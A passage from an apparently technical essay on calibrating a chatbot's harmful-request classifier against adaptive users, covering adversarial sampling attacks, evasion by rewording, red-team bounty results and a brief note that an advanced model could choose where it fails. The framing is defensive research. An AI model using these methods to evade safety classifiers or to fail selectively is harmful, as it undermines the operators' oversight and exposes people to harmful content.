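The bounds for drifting traffic allow inputs to change over time, but not in response to which earlier inputs the operator chose to label. Users may be able to learn which inputs were labeled. Suppose the operator keeps a random 1% of exchanges as calibration data and warns anyone whose request a reviewer judges harmful. Someone who sends many harmful requests can then tell from the warnings which ones the operator kept, and choose the next request accordingly. With enough control over the scores, that person can make a large random sample thoroughly misleading.

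The dependence can also arise without bad intent. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of navigation apps, which estimate congestion from a sample of drivers and then change that congestion by sending drivers along the faster roads.

### The step that fails

The usual proof for a single threshold assumes that the day's traffic is fixed before the operator samples it. Some fixed number of exchanges score above the threshold, and the operator keeps each one with probability p. The number kept therefore follows a binomial distribution, and a Chernoff bound limits how far it can stray from its mean. If users see which exchanges the operator keeps while they are still sending messages, the number of exchanges above the threshold can depend on the earlier draws, and the binomial calculation no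 longer applies.

The proof can be repaired for one threshold fixed in advance. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, point out that the operator still keeps the next exchange with probability p, whatever has happened before. The number of high-scoring exchanges in the sample, divided by p, therefore estimates the number in the traffic so far, and each new exchange changes the difference between the two by zero on average. This makes the difference a martingale, and bounds for martingales don't require independent inputs. They show that a sample of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough, which is 2,952 examples for 95% confidence and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 for independent inputs, and the martingale bound is larger only because its constant is looser.

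The repair doesn't extend to all thresholds at once. The standard proof of uniform convergence counts the ways thresholds can split a list of scores. A threshold can split four different scores in only five ways, by flagging none of them or the top one, two, three or four. If the scores are fixed and the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each one, the chance that some threshold flags every score that wasn't kept and none that was is 5 in 16. For 20 fixed scores, it is 21 in 2²⁰, or about 0.002%. But if the scores depend on the coin tosses, there is no single list whose splits we can count, and an opponent can raise that chance to 100%.

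The rank rule fails for a similar reason. Its proof relies on a fixed score that exactly 0.1% of harmless inputs exceed, but an opponent who reacts to which inputs were sampled can change that score.

### The sampling game

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe the problem as a game with a fixed number of rounds. In each round:

1. The opponent submits an input, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.
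2. The operator keeps the input or doesn't, at random.
3. The opponent learns which.

The opponent knows the sampling method but can't predict its random choices. The opponent wins if, at the end, there is a threshold for which the flagged share of the sample differs from the flagged share of the whole stream by more than ε.

Suppose the opponent can give an input any score between 0 and 1. The winning strategy is to keep track of a range, starting with the whole interval, and always submit its midpoint. If the operator keeps the input, the opponent moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. Here is one way that four rounds could go:

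| Round | Range | Score submitted | Operator's choice | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | keep | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | don't keep | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | keep | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.6875 | don't keep | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

The two sampled inputs score 0.5 and 0.625, and the other two inputs in the stream score 0.6875 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.65 flags neither sampled input but flags half of the stream.

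The same thing happens for any sequence of choices. After each round, every kept score lies at or below the bottom of the range and every other score lies at or above the top. The next score falls strictly between the bottom and the top, so the kept scores stay below all the others whether or not the operator keeps it. If the operator keeps 1% of a long stream, some threshold will flag none of the sample and about 99% of the stream.

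An opponent who sends harmful requests would reverse the directions, choosing a lower score after an input is sampled and a higher score after one is not. The sample then contains the highest scores. With a threshold just below them, the measured miss rate is zero, although the classifier misses every harmful request outside the sample.

The attack works even though thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. So we can't use the VC dimension to determine how large a sample has to be when the opponent gets feedback.

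### Littlestone dimension

The right measure of flexibility has to allow for inputs that arrive one at a time and depend on what came before. Nick Littlestone introduced one in 1988 that uses a tree of inputs in place of a list. The tree starts with one input at the top. Below it are two more, one to use if the rule flags the first input and the other if it doesn't, and the tree keeps branching this way. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree for which each possible path has a rule in the family that produces it.

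Take a classifier whose scores are whole numbers from 1 to 7. The first input scores 4. If the rule flags it, the next scores 2, and otherwise 6. The third score again depends on the decision before it:

| First score | Second score | Third score | A threshold that does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: flag | 2: flag | 1: flag | 0.5 |
| 4: flag | 2: flag | 1: pass | 1.5 |
| 4: flag | 2: pass | 3: flag | 2.5 |
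| 4: flag | 2: pass | 3: pass | 3.5 |
| 4: pass | 6: flag | 5: flag | 4.5 |
| 4: pass | 6: flag | 5: pass | 5.5 |
| 4: pass | 6: pass | 7: flag | 6.5 |
| 4: pass | 6: pass | 7: pass | 7.5 |

All eight paths have a threshold, so the dimension is at least 3. A tree of depth 4 would have 16 paths, each needing a different threshold, but thresholds can split seven scores in only eight ways. So the dimension is exactly 3.

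With N possible scores, the dimension is log₂(N + 1) rounded down, which is 9 for 1,000 scores and 19 for a million. If a score can be any number between 0 and 1, there is always another midpoint to submit, so the dimension is infinite. Malliaris and Moran (2022), in *The Unstable Formula Theorem Revisited via Algorithms*, note that it is also infinite for thresholds on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Neighbouring whole numbers have nothing between them, but an opponent can make the tree as deep as they like by starting it at a large enough number.

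A list of inputs is a special case of a tree, in which every node on a level has the same input, so the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension. Dogariu and Yu (2023) also observe this in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*.

The opponent can also use the tree to choose inputs, starting with the one at the top. It takes the "pass" branch if the operator keeps that input and the "flag" branch if not, then does the same with each input it reaches. Some rule in the family matches the resulting path, so it flags exactly the inputs that the operator didn't keep. Alon and colleagues use this argument to prove that every family requires a minimum sample size. If the dimension is d and the operator keeps k of d inputs, the opponent can ensure that some rule flags none of the sample but a share 1 − k/d of the stream.

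### How large the sample must be

Alon and colleagues also prove the converse. A random sample of fixed size can represent a stream of any length, against any opponent and for every rule in the family at once, exactly when the family's Littlestone dimension d is finite. The sample size they prove sufficient is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

This is the earlier formula for independent inputs, with the Littlestone dimension d in place of the VC dimension. Their lower bound shows that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to d for every family. Whether every family also needs the factor 1/ε² is an open question.

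The opponent hasn't yet chosen the inputs, so their proof counts procedures instead of splits. A procedure takes the inputs in order and classifies each one before receiving the next. Earlier work had shown that, for n inputs and a family of dimension d, a list of roughly nᵈ procedures is enough to match every rule in the family on every possible stream. This list is fixed before the game starts, so the martingale bound applies to each procedure as it would to a single fixed threshold. Dividing the failure probability among the procedures gives a sample size with an extra factor of about ln n, which Alon and colleagues remove with a finer argument.

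For thresholds on a grid, a simpler calculation gives actual numbers, because the grid is already a finite list. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev divide the failure probability among N thresholds and get

k = 2 (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

With 95% confidence and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the operator needs these sample sizes:

| Possible thresholds | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1, fixed in advance | 2,952 |
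| 1,000 | 8,478 |
| 1 million | 14,004 |
| 1 billion | 19,530 |

Multiplying the number of thresholds by a thousand adds only about 5,500 to the number of examples needed. Scores are often stored as single-precision numbers, which have about a billion possible values between 0 and 1, so the dimension is finite on a computer. But 19,530 examples is still 26 times the 738 that would be enough for every threshold if the opponent got no feedback.

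The running example's 0.1% limit needs a separate calculation, because a tolerance of 5 points is too large to be useful there. If a threshold breaks the limit on a day with a million harmless exchanges, at least 1,000 of them score above it. If the operator keeps each exchange with probability 1%, the chance of keeping none of the first 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0043%, even if the opponent sees every sampling choice. With 1,000 candidate thresholds fixed in advance, the chance that any of them breaks the limit without a sampled harmless exchange scoring above it is at most 4.3%. The operator can therefore use the lowest candidate that no harmless exchange in the sample exceeds.

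That takes about 10,000 sampled exchanges with 1,000 candidate thresholds, about 16,700 with a million, and about 3,000 with one fixed threshold, which is almost the same as the rank rule's minimum of 2,995. So an operator who fixes 1,000 candidates can protect the false-positive limit against this kind of opponent with a little over three times as much data as the rank rule's minimum.

### What the opponent would need

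The attack is much harder on a real chatbot than in theory. A chatbot operator has no reason to tell users which exchanges it samples, so the opponent would have to infer it from effects such as warnings or suspended accounts. If reviewers take a week to act, the opponent must wait a week between rounds or send many messages without feedback.

To create a large gap between sample and stream, the opponent must also supply a good part of the stream. The operator's random choices still represent everyone else's messages fairly, so the gap can't be much larger than the opponent's share. Someone who sends 1,000 of the day's million exchanges could hide up to about 0.1 percentage points of false positives. That equals the whole limit, but the attack would mostly get the sender's own harmless messages flagged.

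The miss rate is easier to distort, because only 100 exchanges a day are harmful. An opponent who sends 50 of them could shift the measured miss rate by up to about 50 percentage points. The opponent would get feedback slowly, though, because with 1% sampling the operator would keep one of their exchanges every two days on average.

The attack's hardest requirement is precision, since halving the range 20 times takes scores accurate to one part in a million. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev make the attack last longer when the operator keeps few inputs. At a sampling rate of 1%, the opponent submits a score 99% of the way up the range instead of at the midpoint. Each input the operator doesn't keep then removes only 1% of the range, while each kept input removes 99%. A typical 100 inputs, one of them kept, shrink the range to about 0.4% of its width.

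With a billion possible scores, the opponent runs out of scores to use after about four inputs are kept. To mislead an operator who collects 59 harmful examples, the attack would need more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible scores, which is why Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call it "theoretical only". An opponent with coarser control can still skew the sample somewhat, and the larger sample sizes allow for that.

Even coarse control over scores isn't easy to get, because the opponent can choose only the words of a message and would need either to see each message's score or to have a copy of the classifier. Hitting a chosen value between two earlier scores, round after round, is also much harder than pushing a score down, which is all the automated search in Leong's experiments had to do.

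### Keeping the sample representative

**The operator can choose the threshold from a fixed grid of candidates.** The operator should round the thresholds, not the scores, because rounding the scores would create ties. The candidates needn't be evenly spaced, and for a 0.1% limit most of them should lie among the highest scores, where the threshold will end up. The operator has to fix the grid before sampling, since candidates taken from the sample's scores would depend on the opponent's choices. Going from a billion candidates to 1,000 reduces the sample size in the table only modestly, by a factor of 2.3.

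**Keeping the sampling secret** helps far more. It removes the third step of the game, in which the opponent learns whether an input was sampled. The opponent then has no advantage over one who wrote the whole stream in advance, so the ordinary sample sizes apply again. This holds even if the opponent sees whether the classifier flags each message and adapts to that, because a flag depends on the score and the current threshold, not on the sampling. In practice, secrecy means giving sampled exchanges the same treatment and response time as others. Reviewers can also hold back any warnings until the sample is complete.

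An operator who stores a day's traffic can draw the sample after the day ends. The traffic is then fixed before the sample is drawn, as the original proof requires. Users may learn the next day what the operator sampled, but by then they can't change the traffic it came from.

Users can also learn about a sample from the threshold it produces. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92, an attentive user can infer that the sample contained many harmless exchanges with high scores. The operator should therefore start a new sample, with new random choices, after each update. The next day's traffic may then depend on old samples, but not on the one the operator is about to draw.

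**Sampling by account.** The operator can draw accounts at random and keep all the exchanges from each one. A person with one account then has either all of their messages sampled or none, so they can't separate sampled messages from unsampled ones. This works best if the operator draws the accounts after the traffic has arrived. If the accounts are drawn in advance, an opponent who learns that one of theirs is in the sample can behave well on that account and attack from the others.

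Sampling by account also reduces precision, as clustering does with red-team examples. With 20 exchanges per account and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within an account, 10,000 exchanges give about as much precision as 3,400 independent ones. Someone who can open thousands of accounts still gets a separate random draw for each one. If the operator can keep the sampling secret, drawing single exchanges is usually more efficient.

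### The stream already seen

All these results compare the sample with the stream it came from. When inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a good estimate for past traffic is also a good estimate for future traffic. But an opponent can make future traffic different, for example by sending harmless messages all week while the operator correctly measures a low error rate, then attacking on Monday. No sample size prevents this, because the sample can't contain inputs that nobody has sent yet.

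An operator can still use the guarantee to assess past traffic, for example to estimate how many harmful exchanges got through last month or to check whether the current threshold has met its limits so far. Reservoir sampling can also keep the estimate valid throughout the month. It stores the first k inputs, then gives the i-th input a k/i chance of replacing a random member of the sample. Alon and colleagues show that such a sample represents the stream so far at every moment, if the numerator of the sample-size formula includes an extra term of order ln ln n, where n is the number of inputs in the stream. Going from one day of the chatbot's traffic to a year's raises ln ln n only from 2.6 to 3.0.

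A correct average can also hide which inputs fail. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made this point about AI models in its 2025 research agenda. Learning theory typically guarantees success on a share 1 − ε of cases and treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model can choose where it fails.

The same reasoning applies to people who try to get past a classifier. At a miss rate of 5%, five harmful exchanges a day get through. If the misses are random, most will probably be ordinary examples of their kind. But if attackers can choose which exchanges get through, those may be the five most dangerous, and an attacker who finds a wording that passes can reuse it.

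## When users change their inputs in response to the threshold

People can still reword blocked messages until they pass, even if the operator keeps the sampling secret, so the scores the operator collects depend on the threshold in use at the time. Collecting more data under the old threshold gives a more precise estimate of the old error rates, but it doesn't show what the error rates would be under a new one.

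### An error that more data cannot remove

Suppose the scores of harmful inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before anyone tries to evade the classifier. Each user can lower an input's score by up to 0.1, and does so only if that gets the input through. At a threshold of 0.80, every harmful input with an original score up to 0.90 passes, so the miss rate is 90%.

The operator sees only the altered inputs. Users with natural scores between 0.80 and 0.90 have lowered them to 0.80, so a tenth of all harmful inputs score exactly 0.80. Another 79% score 0.79 or less, so an operator relying on these data would expect a threshold of 0.79 to miss 79% of harmful inputs. But once the threshold was 0.79, nearly all the users who had stopped at 0.80 would lower their scores slightly further, and the classifier would miss 89%.

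| New threshold | Miss rate expected from data collected at 0.80 | Miss rate after users respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.79 | 79% | 89% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 60% |

With 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 5 percentage points at every threshold if there are 738 harmful examples, and at most 0.05 points if there are 7.4 million. In both cases, the expected miss rate at a threshold of 0.79 is still ten points too low, apart from sampling error.

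In this model, users only lower their scores, so old data can understate the miss rate of a new threshold but never overstate it. Old data can also overstate the false-positive rate, because harmless users who reword a blocked message lower its score too. A threshold that meets the false-positive limit on the old data will therefore still meet it after users respond.

Retuning on fresh data may not fix the problem. Suppose the operator moves the threshold in steps of 0.01 and always picks the highest one with a measured miss rate of at most 50%. From 0.80 they would move to 0.50, where the actual miss rate is 60%, then to 0.49, where it is 59%, and so on down to 0.40, where it is 50%. But when the threshold is at 0.40, users with natural scores between 0.40 and 0.50 have lowered them to 0.40, which leaves a gap in the data. Every threshold in the gap seems to miss only 50%, so the operator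 goes back to 0.50 and the cycle repeats.

### Allowing for the cost of evasion

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. The operator publishes a classifier, and each user then decides whether to change their input. A user gains 1 if the input passes and loses 1 if it doesn't, so users will change a failing input to get it through if the effort, measured on the same scale, is below 2. The operator wants to classify the original input correctly, because rewording a harmful request doesn't make it harmless.

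In the example, lowering a score by 0.1 would take 2 units of effort. If the operator knows this, they can find the best threshold for natural scores and subtract 0.1. With a 50% miss limit, they would use 0.40 instead of 0.50. If harmless users reword just as readily as harmful ones, the lower threshold adds no false alarms, because everyone gets the same decision that 0.50 would have given on natural scores. If only harmful users reword, the classifier also flags every harmless input that scores between 0.40 and 0.50.

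Hardt and colleagues' algorithm works for "separable" costs, where each input has a price and the user pays the difference between the new input's price and the old one's. For a spammer, the price could be the income lost by removing a link to malware. The best classifier is then a threshold on the price. Any other feature is useless to the operator, since users can change it for free.

Their bound requires about 1.7 million labelled examples to come within 5 percentage points of the lowest possible overall error rate with 95% confidence. Most of that number comes from loose constants. If only the miss rate matters, 738 harmful examples with natural scores are enough to estimate it at every threshold after users respond, because the miss rate at threshold t is the share of harmful examples whose natural score is at most t + 0.1.

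Once a classifier is in use, it is hard to get scores for inputs that users haven't changed in response to it. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, point out that a classifier that accepts or rejects everyone gives nobody a reason to change their input. A chatbot operator could get a similar effect by scoring traffic without blocking anything, but harmful requests would get through in the meantime.

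Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's 0.05% flag rate in a shadow deployment, where a system normally scores live traffic without acting on it. Users had no new blocks to respond to, so the rate may change once the system starts blocking. Older safeguards may already have influenced the traffic.

An operator whose only data come from altered inputs can still guarantee that the miss rate stays within a limit if they know the most that anyone can lower a score. If that maximum is 0.1, any harmful input that could pass at threshold t has a natural score of at most t + 0.1. Its observed score can't be higher than its natural score, so the miss rate at t is at most the share of observed harmful scores up to t + 0.1. For a 50% limit, this rule sets the threshold at 0.40 whether the data were collected at a threshold of 0.80 or 0.40, so the cycle stops.

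The assumed maximum may be wrong, for example if an attacker has an automated search tool like the one in Leong's tests. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with deliberate errors in the assumed costs. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when users did only a little gaming.

Real users can also alter a message in more than one way. If there are k ways, each with a separable cost, Hardt and colleagues' method needs a number of examples roughly proportional to k, but its computing time grows as the k-th power of that number. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

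### How evasion affects the number of examples

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) extends the VC dimension to this setting. The strategic VC dimension is the largest number of users for whom the classifiers in a family can produce every combination of decisions after the users have responded. If this dimension is d, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² unaltered examples are enough.

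For a threshold on one score, the strategic VC dimension is still 1, even if some users are better at evasion than others. Each user has a lowest score that they can reach and that is worth the effort, and the classifier flags them if even that score is above the threshold.

The result is less reassuring for classifiers that weigh several features. Sundaram and colleagues show that linear rules on d features have a strategic VC dimension of at most d + 1 if the same change is equally hard to make to every input. If the difficulty can differ between inputs, the dimension can be infinite with only two features, and then no sample size is enough.

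Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, show that this can happen even with one feature and equal costs. A small version of their construction has four rules:

- One passes only the input 1.1.
- One passes only 2.01.
- One passes both 1.11 and 2.11.
- One passes nothing.

These rules have VC dimension 1, because no pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of decisions. If each input can move by up to a third, an input at 1.33 can reach 1.1 or 1.11, and an input at 2.33 can reach 2.01 or 2.11. The four rules then give this pair all four combinations. Larger families of the same kind can make the dimension arbitrarily high.

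Such rules are artificial, and Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise for most practical rules. The strategic dimension is finite if both the rules and the possible moves can be written as formulas with a fixed number of adjustable values, built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. That covers linear rules, decision trees and common neural networks.

Cohen and colleagues instead suppose that each input has at most k alternatives, such as rewordings, that a user could switch to. If the operator knows the alternatives, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about log k, which they prove is unavoidable. Raising k from 1,000 to a million would only double that factor.

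An operator who doesn't know the alternatives available to users can need many more samples. Suppose the operator has 100 possible descriptions of what users can do, one of which is right, and some classifier in the family makes no errors. Cohen and colleagues' bound then has an extra term of k times the logarithm of 100, which is about 4,600 when k = 1,000, compared with about 7 for log k. The true requirement may be lower, because the minimum they prove grows only with the logarithm of the number of descriptions.

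A similar gap appears when a system has to learn as inputs arrive. The number of mistakes it may have to make grows with log k if it sees each original input first, but with k if it sees only altered inputs. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) adapts the Littlestone dimension to give the exact number for learners that see only altered inputs and make no random choices, provided some rule in the family is always right.

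Setting the threshold is hard partly because the operator learns less from a harmful input that passes than from a harmless one that is flagged. In Ahmadi and colleagues' model, users who can't get past the classifier don't change their input, so a flagged input is unaltered. A harmful input that passes may have been altered, and the operator can't tell what the same user would have sent under a different threshold.

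### When rewording makes a request safer

These results treat every change as evasion, but some users may respond to a block by asking for something less dangerous. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) study rules designed to encourage real improvement, such as insurance pricing that rewards safer driving.

In their model, each unit a person moves lowers their payoff by c, and passing the threshold raises it by 1. Anyone who falls short by at most 1/c therefore moves exactly to the threshold, and everyone else stays where they are. The best threshold produces the largest average improvement, which depends on how many people are just below the threshold. A threshold that accurately identifies qualified people may lead very few others to improve.

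The improvement comes in degrees, so Haghtalab and colleagues use the pseudo-dimension. For linear thresholds, it is at most of order k, where k is now the number of independent features the operator can see. The number of examples is of order

(k + ln(1/δ)) / (c²ε²)

This is the earlier sample-size formula with the range H set to 1/c, because nobody moves further than that. If people can move twice as far, the operator needs four times as many examples. The examples must come from before deployment, and the operator must already know how each change affects true quality. For a chatbot, that would mean knowing how much safer each reworded request is.

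### Stable and optimal thresholds

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) treats the distribution of inputs as a function of the deployed rule, without specifying how hard it is for users to change their inputs. A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the distribution it produces, so retraining on new data would return the same rule. A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule has a lower loss once users have responded.

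In general, neither property implies the other, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. In the retuning cycle, 0.40 was the highest threshold that met the 50% limit, so it was optimal, but it wasn't stable because data collected there pointed to 0.50. A stable threshold can also be a bad one. Suppose an operator chooses between two thresholds by their total daily cost from misses and false alarms:

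| Threshold in use | Estimated cost of 0.90 | Estimated cost of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 120 |
| 0.60 | 90 | 70 |

Thresholds of 0.60 and 0.90 are both stable, because each has the lower loss on data collected while it is in use. An operator who starts at 0.90 will stay there with a loss of 100, although the loss at 0.60 would be only 70. This could happen if a strict threshold made many attackers give up, because the operator can't see that effect in data collected at 0.90.

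Retuning converges when a change in the threshold leads users to shift their inputs' scores by less than that change. Suppose the operator always sets the threshold at the score that 5% of recent harmful inputs fall at or below, and this 5% score is 0.2 + 0.5t when the current threshold is t. Starting from 0.80, the threshold moves to 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and so on, halving its distance from 0.40 each time. If users lowered the 5% score by more than the operator had lowered the threshold, the threshold would move further from 0.40 each time.

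*Performative Prediction* shows that retraining converges to a single stable rule if the distribution shifts by less than γ/β for each unit of change in the rule. This requires a loss that curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the rule changes, and whose slope changes at a rate of at most β as the rule or the data change. A miss rate doesn't meet the first requirement, because each input is either a miss or not, so the loss jumps instead of curving.

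Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a rule can converge to a stable point and still be far from optimal. They identify conditions under which the loss after users respond is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest, and they give methods that search for the optimum directly.

Either way, the operator has to count deployments as well as examples. In the halving example, getting within 0.01 of the stable threshold takes six deployments, however many examples the operator collects under each one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the choice, after each new example, between deploying an updated rule and collecting more examples under the current one. Deploying too often can shift the distribution so much that the process doesn't settle.

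Each deployment must also last long enough for users to adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) criticises earlier work for assuming that users respond as soon as the rule changes. If attackers need two weeks to find new wordings, data from the first few days will make a new threshold look better than it is. Six deployments of two weeks each would take about three months.

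### Trying several thresholds at once

An operator can save time by assigning users at random to groups with different thresholds. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so later differences in their miss rates come from the thresholds or from chance. In the first example, the miss rate would be 90% in the group at 0.80 and 80% in the group at 0.70. With data from 0.80 alone, the operator would estimate 70% for a threshold of 0.70.

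The experiment measures the miss rate only at the thresholds it includes. If a lower threshold never lets more harmful inputs through, the miss rate at 0.75 is between 80% and 90%. To narrow that range, the operator would need another group or an assumption about users.

Each group also needs its own harmful examples. To measure three miss rates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all three, Hoeffding's inequality requires 958 independent examples per group, or 2,874 in total. Ten thresholds would require about 12,000. The running example has 100 harmful exchanges a day, so even the smaller experiment would take about a month if reviewers found all of them.

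There are also risks:

- **Harm.** A group with a higher threshold lets more harmful requests through. For severe harms, the operator may be willing to test only lower thresholds, which produce more false alarms.
- **Contact between groups.** Users can share wordings, so a disguise developed in a strict group may spread to a lenient one. Someone with several accounts can compare the groups and attack from the most lenient.
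- **Scale.** Few attackers will bother to work around a threshold that affects 1% of accounts. If the operator then applies it to everyone, evasion may become more common than in the experiment.

Learning from deployments alone can also be slow. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) study an operator who doesn't know how hard it is for users to change their inputs and sees only how they respond to each rule. They measure the operator's excess loss, which is its total loss minus what the best single rule would have lost if users had responded to that rule. According to *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022), the excess loss over T rounds is of order √d·T^(3/4), where d is the number of features. Cutting the average excess per round tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds, whereas cutting an ordinary sampling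 error tenfold takes 100 times as many examples.

That result also assumes that users care only about the current decision. An attacker who plans to return could hold back during an experiment so that the operator chooses a lenient threshold.

### What red-team effort measures

Red-teamers respond to the classifier they are attacking, which stored examples can't do. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems this way, by counting the high-risk vulnerabilities that participants found in each:

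| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Earlier two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system's rate of one in about 198,000 attempts counts successful strategies rather than harmful inputs that pass, so it is not a miss rate. The attempts before a successful strategy may include many failed versions of it, and some attempts may have passed without producing a high-risk vulnerability. Someone with a working strategy can reuse it, so the system's miss rate on their harmful inputs could be close to 100%.

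The number of attempts counted also depends partly on the classifier, because Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. They did this to exclude people who were using the access for other purposes, but it would also exclude someone who evaded the classifier almost every time.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, one success in 198,000 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million attempts. But participants learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. Future attackers also aren't a random draw from the same group, and may have different skills, tools and motives. For both reasons, the interval can't reliably predict how often future attackers will succeed.

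Even if attempts were independent, the comparison between systems would be weak. The earlier cascade and the final system had six vulnerabilities between them. If the two were equally strong, the final system would have at most one of the six about half the time. The testing conditions also changed between the second and third campaigns. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants test questions with marking criteria, and increased the rewards for attacks that worked on many questions.

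The hours are more informative than the rate because they indicate how much effort evasion takes, which Hardt and colleagues' method requires as an input. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to develop. That figure is for one person under one set of rewards, and other people might need much less time if they copied the attack. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even if the classifier was perfect, so an attacker may not need to lower a score.

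The result for the earlier cascade depended heavily on who was attacking. In 569,000 attempts, bounty participants found no attack that made the system answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

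## Updating the threshold after every labelled input

Most of the guarantees so far are about future inputs, so they need an assumption that links those inputs to the calibration data. An operator who can't defend such an assumption can instead adjust the threshold after every labelled input and accept a guarantee about the inputs that have already arrived. With a suitable rule, the operator can be certain that between 0.09% and 0.11% of any million consecutive labelled harmless exchanges were false alarms, regardless of who sent them or why.

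The result follows from arithmetic, so it has no failure probability δ. But it gives the operator no information about the next exchange. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker because it holds only on average over the stream.

### Regret against the best fixed threshold

Learning theorists usually judge such a system by its regret. The operator incurs a loss whenever the current threshold misclassifies an input. Regret is the operator's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold, chosen afterwards with every label known. If regret grows more slowly than the number of inputs T, the operator's average loss approaches that of the best fixed threshold.

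If the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, an opponent can make regret grow in proportion to T. Balcan describes a version of the halving attack from the sampling game. The opponent takes the range of thresholds that have made no mistakes so far, presents the input at its midpoint, and tosses a coin to decide whether that input is harmful. The operator has to classify the input before the toss, so they are wrong half the time. The thresholds in one half of the range classify it correctly, and the opponent continues with that half. After a million inputs, the operator has made about 500,000 mistakes, and some threshold has made none.

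The attack works, as before, because thresholds on a continuum have infinite Littlestone dimension. Alon and colleagues proved that the lowest regret anyone can guarantee is of order √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension.

### Multiplicative weights on a grid

A grid of N candidate thresholds makes the dimension finite, and a simple algorithm then works:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
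2. For each input, pick a candidate at random with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Once the label arrives, multiply each candidate's weight by exp(−λ × its loss on that input), where λ is a small constant.

The opponent may know all the weights but must choose the input before the random draw.

To bound the regret, suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and let L be the operator's expected total loss and L* the best candidate's. The total weight starts at N. It ends at no less than exp(−λL*), because the best candidate alone has that much. Each input also multiplies the total by at most exp(−λℓ + λ²/8), where ℓ is the operator's expected loss on it. Combining these facts and taking logarithms gives

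L − L* ≤ (ln N)/λ + λT/8

The best choice of λ makes the right-hand side √(T ln N / 2).

With 1,000 candidates and a million labelled inputs, the regret is at most about 1,860 mistakes, or less than 0.2% of inputs. But in the running example, a classifier that never flags anything makes only 100 mistakes a day, and the regret bound, averaged per day, takes 345 days to fall below that. Counting a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss.

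As with additive and relative accuracy, the operator can do much better by using the fact that the best threshold rarely errs. The same argument also gives

L ≤ (λL* + ln N) / (1 − exp(−λ))

Suppose each false alarm adds 1 to the loss and each miss adds 100. A threshold exactly at the running example's two limits has a daily loss of 1,500, from 1,000 false alarms and five misses, while never flagging has a daily loss of 10,000. If the best candidate's daily loss is 1,500, the algorithm's loss is at most about 3,400 on the first day and at most 53,400 over 30 days, compared with 45,000 over 30 days for the best candidate.

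These figures assume that the operator learns the right label for every exchange, which is too expensive at a million exchanges a day. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either decides on an input or asks for its label, but never both. It asks at random and gives each label more weight to make up for the missing ones. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), where T is the number of inputs. With 1,000 candidates and a million inputs, the system requests about 10,000 labels, and the regret bound is about 63,000, or 6% of inputs.

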